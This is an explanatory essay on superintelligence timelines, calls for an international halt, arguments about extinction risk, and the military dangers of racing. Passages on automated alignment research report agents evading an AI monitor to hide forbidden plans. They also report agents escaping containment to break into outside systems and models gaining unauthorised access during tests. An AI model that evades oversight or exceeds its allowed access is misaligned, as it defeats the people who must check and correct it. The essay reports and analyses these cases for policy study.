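# Deriving an international halt on superintelligence from short timelines

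## Superintelligence forecasts and the calls for a halt

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and some forecasters think one of them could succeed within a few years. Some people who find this credible want governments to impose a halt, which is an internationally enforced stop to development towards superintelligence by every company and state until stated conditions are met. A halt differs from a pause, which is a temporary stop by one company or country, or by agreement for a fixed period. It also differs from pacing, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

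### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Other definitions require only "most" tasks. Scher and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. AGI would probably come before superintelligence.

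Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI", a newer and unrelated usage. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to a White House fact sheet on Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, both governments were adopting the term and setting up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue is about AI in general, and its name doesn't show that the two governments have agreed anything about machines that outperform humans.

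Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard because a modern system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, and nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Developers have also failed to train lying and rule-gaming out of current models. Scher and colleagues infer from these problems that companies are not on course to solve alignment before they reach superintelligence.

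Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but so do better methods, and a model trained today outperforms one trained with the same compute a few years ago. This improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and until recently it depended almost entirely on human researchers.

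That dependence is why so much of the forecasting concerns AI that can do AI research. A company with a system that matched its research staff could run many copies at once, around the clock. The copies could find better training methods and use them to produce a better AI researcher, which would make the next round faster. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. On this view, going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take less time than reaching human-level AI.

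The loop is slowed because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and because a better method improves the next model only after someone has trained it, which takes time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, added this training delay to its model in August 2026 and got somewhat slower progress. To allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also required the step from automated coding to expert-level AI to take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

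### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Headlines about "timelines" mix several events, some of which would come well before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project separates them. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Superintelligence comes after a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is roughly what other people mean by AGI.

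The group's forecasts have moved substantially, both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. By January 2026 the press was reporting that the dates had slipped; Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence as 2034. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved these dates slightly earlier still and clarified that they assume development as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention.

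A simplified version of the August method shows where such dates come from. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, every *d* months, and that the automated coder arrives when *u* reaches some threshold. The wait is then

*d* × log₂[(*u* at threshold − 1) / (*u* today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With those numbers, reaching the threshold would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months, ending in late 2027. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs well, and Kokotajlo thought today's speed-up might be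 as low as 1.04.

In November 2026 the evidence changed, or at least forecasters' reading of it did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still directed the work. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling, unless the staff overestimate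 their productivity or much of the research is limited by something other than their output.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

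This is a large revision to base mainly on one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the attribution to AI. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published in haste and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

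Two other forecasts give dates for superintelligence itself, which the November figures do not. In an interview before the November update, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview published on 16 November, he gave a roughly one-in-three chance that AI far beyond human ability would appear within a year at the current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

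In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously but thinks some people overreact by treating it as the baseline. He puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also calls that researcher "superintelligence", so his odds and Christiano's are for different things.

Several other forecasts predate the METR investigation and also concern something short of superintelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) extrapolated that AI could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The longest estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which the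 median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. To count as AGI in that forecast, AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Different definitions explain only some of this spread. METR's February research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that changing one assumption in the AI Futures model could shift the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The assumption concerns whether each successive doubling of the length of task AI can handle gets easier. The August update added forecasts based on programmers' speed-up and on company revenue to reduce that dependence, and the three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all three and admit that they may have leaned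 unconsciously towards their existing views.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the data rather than the model, comparing the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real assignments turn out to be messier than benchmark tasks, and those that AI completes are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not published the same detail, while METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. The most alarming and the most deflating evidence therefore come from different companies and measure different things, and both may be accurate. They do not settle whether a system that improves fast on tasks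 with clear scores will soon be able to run a research programme, where the scores are seldom clear.

### Who has called for a halt

The first widely publicised call was for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. No major laboratory stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a pause or a halt. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of some AI companies.

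On 22 October 2025, FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its 2023 letter had set a limit at one existing model for a period of months. The new statement instead calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Even a proof of safety that satisfied every scientist would therefore not be enough to lift the ban if the public still objected.

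The signatories are an unusually broad political mix for AI policy. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. FLI says the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did too. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* has drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

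The statement could attract such a broad range of signatories partly because it is so short. It gives no date, proposes no treaty or enforcement body, and does not define where work on ordinary AI becomes work on superintelligence. In a comment that FLI released with it, Russell said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz valued it for making a widespread opinion visible, which he thought did not require asking for any particular policy in the short term. A signature is thus good evidence that someone opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but weak evidence that they would accept inspections of data centres or sanctions against a country that refused them.

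Of the groups that campaign for a halt, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the most detailed position. Its president Nate Soares and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's governance team, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators for a prohibition. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful systems.

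In late 2026 people with other backgrounds joined them, mostly asking for less. Lifland and colleagues now recommend that companies pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally starting with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out Christiano's view that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Christiano helped invent one of the standard methods for training AI on human feedback. He was on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but spoke only for himself.

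Believing that superintelligence is near does not by itself lead anyone to call for a halt. Donald Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, which seems more urgent the sooner one expects superintelligence. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet he runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report his explanation that others would build it without him. People who want their country to build superintelligence first may agree with those who want to ban it everywhere about when it will arrive, and even about the danger, so their different conclusions must depend on what else they believe.

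## The argument from extinction risk to a worldwide ban

People who want a worldwide ban combine the expectation that superintelligence may be near with several other beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's governance team and ControlAI word the argument differently, but the steps are much the same:

1. Someone may build superintelligence soon.
2. On the present course nobody will have solved alignment by then, and a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
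3. Even a 10% chance of human extinction is too high for governments to accept.
4. A superintelligence built in any country would endanger people in every country.
5. Nothing cheaper than stopping would lower the risk enough.

The argument's conclusion is that every country must stop work towards superintelligence, and that the countries that agree must enforce the ban against any that refuse.

### Who holds which premise

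The three groups differ most over how likely extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as close to certain. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky telling a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who doubt a treaty would hold are picturing a 5% chance of death and a 95% chance of great power. They think the evidence doesn't support odds that good.

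MIRI's governance team argues for a ban by assuming a 10% risk of extinction, although its members think the risk is higher. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls loss of human control the "default" outcome of superintelligence built in the near term, and the team uses the lower figure for readers who don't share that view. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, gives no figure. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, he relies on warnings from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and on his claim that no technical solution is in sight.

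The odds of extinction that governments accept affect how stable a ban would be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any government that understands the danger to keep to a ban out of fear for its own people's lives. They concede that a government that believed the 5% figure might be reckless enough to gamble. Arguing from 10% persuades more people, but anyone who does so must therefore expect more cheating and plan for heavier enforcement.

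The argument does not depend much on when superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that someone will eventually build it, and Barnett and Scher assume that dangerous systems will arrive within years or decades. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 could accept the other four premises and still want a ban, though forecasts of 2027 or 2028 make one more urgent.

### Whether alignment will fail

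The book's case for failure starts with how training produces goals. Developers reward a system for succeeding at tasks, and a system that succeeds reliably will act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen. But training selects for good behaviour only in the training environment, and many goals could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human appetite, since evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream and other food that does them no good. A superintelligence might acquire strange goals that give it no reason to keep people alive. Its developers might discover this too late, as engineers often discover a space probe's defects only after launch.

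Kraus finds this argument vivid but unproven. AI companies have engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes, whereas evolution had none. A misaligned system would also have to defeat humanity, and intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder, and cheap AI monitors could watch for plotting. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose the system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either.

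Kraus also questions the book's assumption of a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to be fatal. Techniques that work on one generation of AI might keep working on the next if capability rises gradually, but they might fail without warning if it jumps. Nobody has shown which is more likely, and this question accounts for much of the disagreement about the odds.

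The blog post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly describes an AI takeover as plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. It also expresses concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. The post draws on earlier arguments by Paul Christiano, among others. Christiano has called for developers to slow down, which shows that people can doubt the book's odds and still be alarmed.

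These critics weaken the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but not the argument that starts from a 10% chance of it. Kraus himself concludes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### The 10% criterion

Scher and colleagues defend their criterion by comparing AI with other industries. Governments routinely require strict safety measures against accidents, such as those at nuclear power plants, that are hundreds of times less likely than extinction from AI and would kill millions of times fewer people. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 830 million deaths. Even a 1% chance amounts to 83 million, so the criterion doesn't depend on the exact probability.

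The evidence for the 10% figure is weaker than Scher and colleagues' use of it suggests. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues also cite Yoshua Bengio, who gave 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who gave 10–25%. Both men were estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which some people might survive. All these figures are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to calculate from.

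The comparison with nuclear power is also limited. Regulators license reactors that meet a set standard, which is a precedent for strict rules, but justifying a ban takes a further argument. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually the wrong way to handle a dangerous technology, but they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous.

The argument needs the premise that no less restrictive measure would be enough, because calling a risk unacceptable doesn't show which response would reduce it most. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% on the present course and strict licensing would cut it to 2%. Suppose also that a halt would remove the risk entirely if it held, but has a 30% chance of collapsing and leaving the risk at 10%. The overall risk under a halt is then 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, which is worse than under licensing. If licensing would cut the risk only to 8%, the halt is much better.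 Someone who finds a 10% risk unacceptable could therefore favor either measure, depending on how well each would work.

The size of the original risk matters when it is weighed against the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues list several. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. These drawbacks hardly matter if extinction is otherwise nearly certain, but they might be decisive if the risk is 1%. The reviewers' dispute with the book is therefore relevant to policy, even though they agree with it that the risk is too high.

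### The case against cheaper measures

MIRI objects to ordinary licensing because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a regulator would have no safe design to require. This is a good reason not to let a regulator approve superintelligence based on today's tests. The objection doesn't apply to a regulator who rejects every application until someone can demonstrate safety, but that would in effect be a national ban.

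Another proposal is to build defences and make society more resilient, as people do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help produce at least one weapon, possibly a biological one, that is cheap to use and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers could first use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet secured. Defences would be even less effective against a superintelligence that could invent kinds of attack nobody had anticipated.

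Barnett and Scher also compare a halt with three broader directions the world might take. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both if the US government races to build superintelligence first and if private companies continue under light regulation. They rate that risk as medium in a standoff where great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, because the threats would slow development, but they rate the risk of war in that standoff as high. They rate a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and as medium risk for locking in something harmful, such as a permanent authoritarian regime.

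These ratings come from two people who already favour a halt, and rest mainly on a general description of each scenario. In the halt scenario, the world coordinates. If major states refused and others tried to stop them by force, it would be hard to call the risk of war low. The comparison shows why MIRI's team prefers a successful halt, but gives little evidence about whether an attempted halt would be better than a well-run alternative.

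Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also rejects slowing down. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that pacing would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. He goes further than MIRI's team, which thinks even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. Unless extra time for research is worthless, a slowdown would do some good, and the disagreement should be about how much.

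Barnett and Scher support one step that is less drastic than a halt. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, before deciding whether to use it. In May 2025 this was their main request, because they saw too little political will for anything more. Someone who thinks the risk is well under 10% could support an off switch as insurance. They acknowledge that a government might abuse it for authoritarian ends, and rely on careful design and shared control to limit that danger.

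### Why one country cannot do it alone

According to Scher and colleagues, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These estimates date from late 2025 and come from comparing existing models, so they describe how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current position. As Scher and colleagues say, it is unclear how long it would then take to get from there to superintelligence. After six months the American pause would no longer hold back the most advanced AI in the world, but superintelligence might still be years away. Followers might also take longer than expected if they had been relying on the leader's ideas. The estimates therefore give good reason to doubt that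 a national pause would last, but they don't reliably indicate when disaster would follow.

MIRI's team doesn't rule out a national pause as a first step. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate with other countries. Because stopping would be a sacrifice, it would also show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. If its lead were too small for that, the United States and China would have to stop at the same time.

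A short lead is also a problem for people who want their country to win the race. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that a plan to race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. He compares continuing at the present pace to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

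The demand that every country stop assumes that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere. This assumption holds if one misaligned system could overpower the world. It is weaker if, as Kraus thinks possible, other AI systems and better security could contain such a system. Miotti gives a separate reason for including every country. He argues that even if a brilliant scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with a system that could kill everyone. Some form of enforcement would therefore still be necessary.

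Both groups accept that enforcement might involve coercion. Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies, and says he wants a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. Yudkowsky and Soares would make the threat of military force explicit in advance so that nobody misjudges it, and would accept war if a country that broke the ban chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Threatening a nuclear-armed country would carry its own chance of killing millions of people, which a fair comparison has to count as a risk of the halt.

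### Why the halt might last decades

MIRI's team argues that alignment could take decades and that nobody knows how long it will take, so an agreement should be able to last that long. A short halt might expire with the problem unsolved, and leaders could lift a long one early. Scher and colleagues also think governments would want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has managed nuclear weapons for more than eighty years, and say that another eighty before superintelligence "might well be enough".

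Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the halt. Alignment research would need to become a strong field with a years-long record of solving the problems it took on, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

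The demand for a track record is hard to reconcile with the book's account of why alignment is difficult. During a halt, researchers could test their methods only on systems below the permitted level. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success on systems too weak to kill anyone is poor evidence that a method will work on systems strong enough to kill everyone. If so, even decades of successful tests would not show that the methods work on the stronger systems, and only a much deeper theoretical understanding could justify lifting the ban. Extra time might produce that understanding, but it might not. The case for such a long halt is weaker if methods do carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones.

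A long halt also has more chances to fail. If an agreement had a steady 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years, 55% of lasting thirty and 20% of lasting eighty. The 2% is illustrative, and the annual risk could fall as institutions matured or rise as the technology spread. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement may not last long enough. They imagine leaders having to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

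### Whether AI could do the alignment research

The main objection to a decades-long halt is that AI might do the necessary research much faster. The automated researchers that might speed up progress towards superintelligence could work on alignment instead, and perhaps do decades of work in a pause of months. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this idea but later disbanded it, while Anthropic is still pursuing the idea. Kraus considers it perhaps the most important reason for optimism.

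Scher and colleagues call the plan an irresponsible gamble, though they say it might work if companies had a detailed version of it and were much more cautious than they are now. The first AI systems as capable as human researchers may be unable to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would increase the danger that the research is meant to remove. The early systems may also be misaligned, and people would then have to find a way to get useful work from them while guarding against them.

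Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Kraus finds this rather bold. A blog post titled *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* develops the same doubt, arguing that more labour will finish the job sooner if alignment is like shovelling sand, but that no amount of human-level AI labour will help if there is bedrock underneath. The post also predicts that most companies would use the automated researchers to improve AI capabilities rather than alignment.

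The best evidence against this pessimism comes from 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported an AI agent that reduced several kinds of bad behaviour in language models with minimal human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented agents that worked on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

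A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It read the research literature, proposed a training method, used the method on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark the score measured how far the method had moved the model towards perfect behaviour:

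(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks for each failure so that a method got no credit if it left any of them unimproved. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

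Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven because, unlike the people, the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

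Another experiment came closer to the optimists' plan, in which each AI system aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a general capability index, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a system could align one far more capable than itself.

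These results weaken MIRI's claim that early systems may be too slow to help, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. They don't answer the objection that nobody could recognise a correct solution, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where they could score solutions with a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new, and that dangerous behaviour may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make testing much slower. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers.

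The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these cases were fairly harmless, with an agent rerunning the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

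Events outside the laboratory gave more reason for concern. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic has since reported four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Its pre-release checks had not revealed that the models would behave so badly. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as a simulation. Automated alignment research depends on such monitors, so the finding supports MIRI's doubts about whether people could trust that research.

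Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence for the book's account of a superintelligence with hostile aims. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. When it re-created the worst case in a simulation, two newer models took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model responsible. That suggests training can reduce the problem, although 30% is still very high and a simulation may not predict real-world behaviour. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science" and concludes that the industry should pace development.

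A halt would not necessarily prevent automated alignment research. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, and the August study used one. But Scher and colleagues say that once a system can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. The strongest models of late 2026 may be close to that point. Anyone negotiating a halt now would have to decide whether those models could keep working on alignment and how to stop their owners from using them to build more capable AI.

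## The argument that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose

A government that doubts superintelligence would kill everyone might still have reason to want a halt. A second argument for one starts from the beliefs of people who favour national acceleration, the policy of developing the most capable AI before rival states do. They think superintelligence would make the first country to build it so powerful that coming second would be too dangerous. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that if supporters of a race are right about the military stakes, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

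### What the racers assume

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from the case for racing without defending either. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments act rationally to protect their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no military reason to race.

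The military assumption is demanding. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability and a system that can neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, because a country that can still retaliate is not defenceless. Someone who wants to build superintelligence for profit or economic growth need not believe any of this. The argument is therefore aimed at governments and their advisers, and does not address the commercial motives of AI companies.

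### Three dangers

The earliest danger is war. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other largely because each could retaliate. If an American system were about to remove that ability, China and Russia would have as much reason to fear it as Americans would have to fear a Chinese one. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think such an attack could be limited to cyber operations, conventional weapons or small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not retaliate with full force. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

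A rival could also steal the technology, as Soviet spies did with the original Manhattan Project. Tighter security would make theft harder, but rivals would then be more tempted to attack, and moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a country could race without much risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing, and the country has no need to race either.
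- It hides how far it has got. It would have to conceal its construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers from foreign intelligence services.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. They then have less reason to attack, but only because the race is close, which leaves nobody any time to spare for safety.

The race is probably close at present, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind in late 2025. If so, war is less likely now than it would be if the United States pulled far ahead, which is a problem for the view that a long lead is the way to stay safe. One weakness of the argument about war is that it requires rivals to see the jump coming, and a jump sudden enough to be decisive might leave them no time to react. Katzke and Futerman rely on the largest data centres being easy to observe, and concede that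 better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

They take no position on how likely loss of control is, arguing only that the racers' assumptions make it both worse and more probable. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The fast jump that makes the system decisive would leave little time to check whether methods that controlled the previous system still worked, and competition would push developers to spend less on such checks.

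The remaining danger exists even if the United States wins and stays in control. The few people directing the system, perhaps a company's executives or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely and would probably end liberal democracy, which the race was meant to protect. A fast and secret project would also give the public no say in how the system was used. This is a good objection to racing in the name of democracy. It is less likely to dissuade a leader who expects to be one of the few people in charge, and it does not apply directly to the Chinese government.

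Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, has made a related argument against the "entente" that Dario Amodei proposed in 2024, a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve military superiority. Amodei has since called for pacing. Tegmark calls the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" because he expects everyone to lose if anyone builds it. He doesn't think the United States or China needs a treaty to stop at home. He argues that neither American officials nor the Chinese Communist Party have an interest in letting a domestic company build something that would take power away from them. Once both countries had banned it at home, he expects they would share an interest in banning it everywhere.

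When asked what he would advise if China proved determined to race, Tegmark repeated that both governments would stop out of self-interest, and blamed misinformation for their failure to do so. His answer is convincing if superintelligence is almost certain to escape control, but if the risk is moderate, a country that stops alone may lose the race.

### Why the rivals face a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers turn the race for superintelligence into a trust dilemma, which other writers call a stag hunt or an assurance game. Each side then prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Supporters of racing often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. In that case, an agreement to stop fails unless something enforces it.

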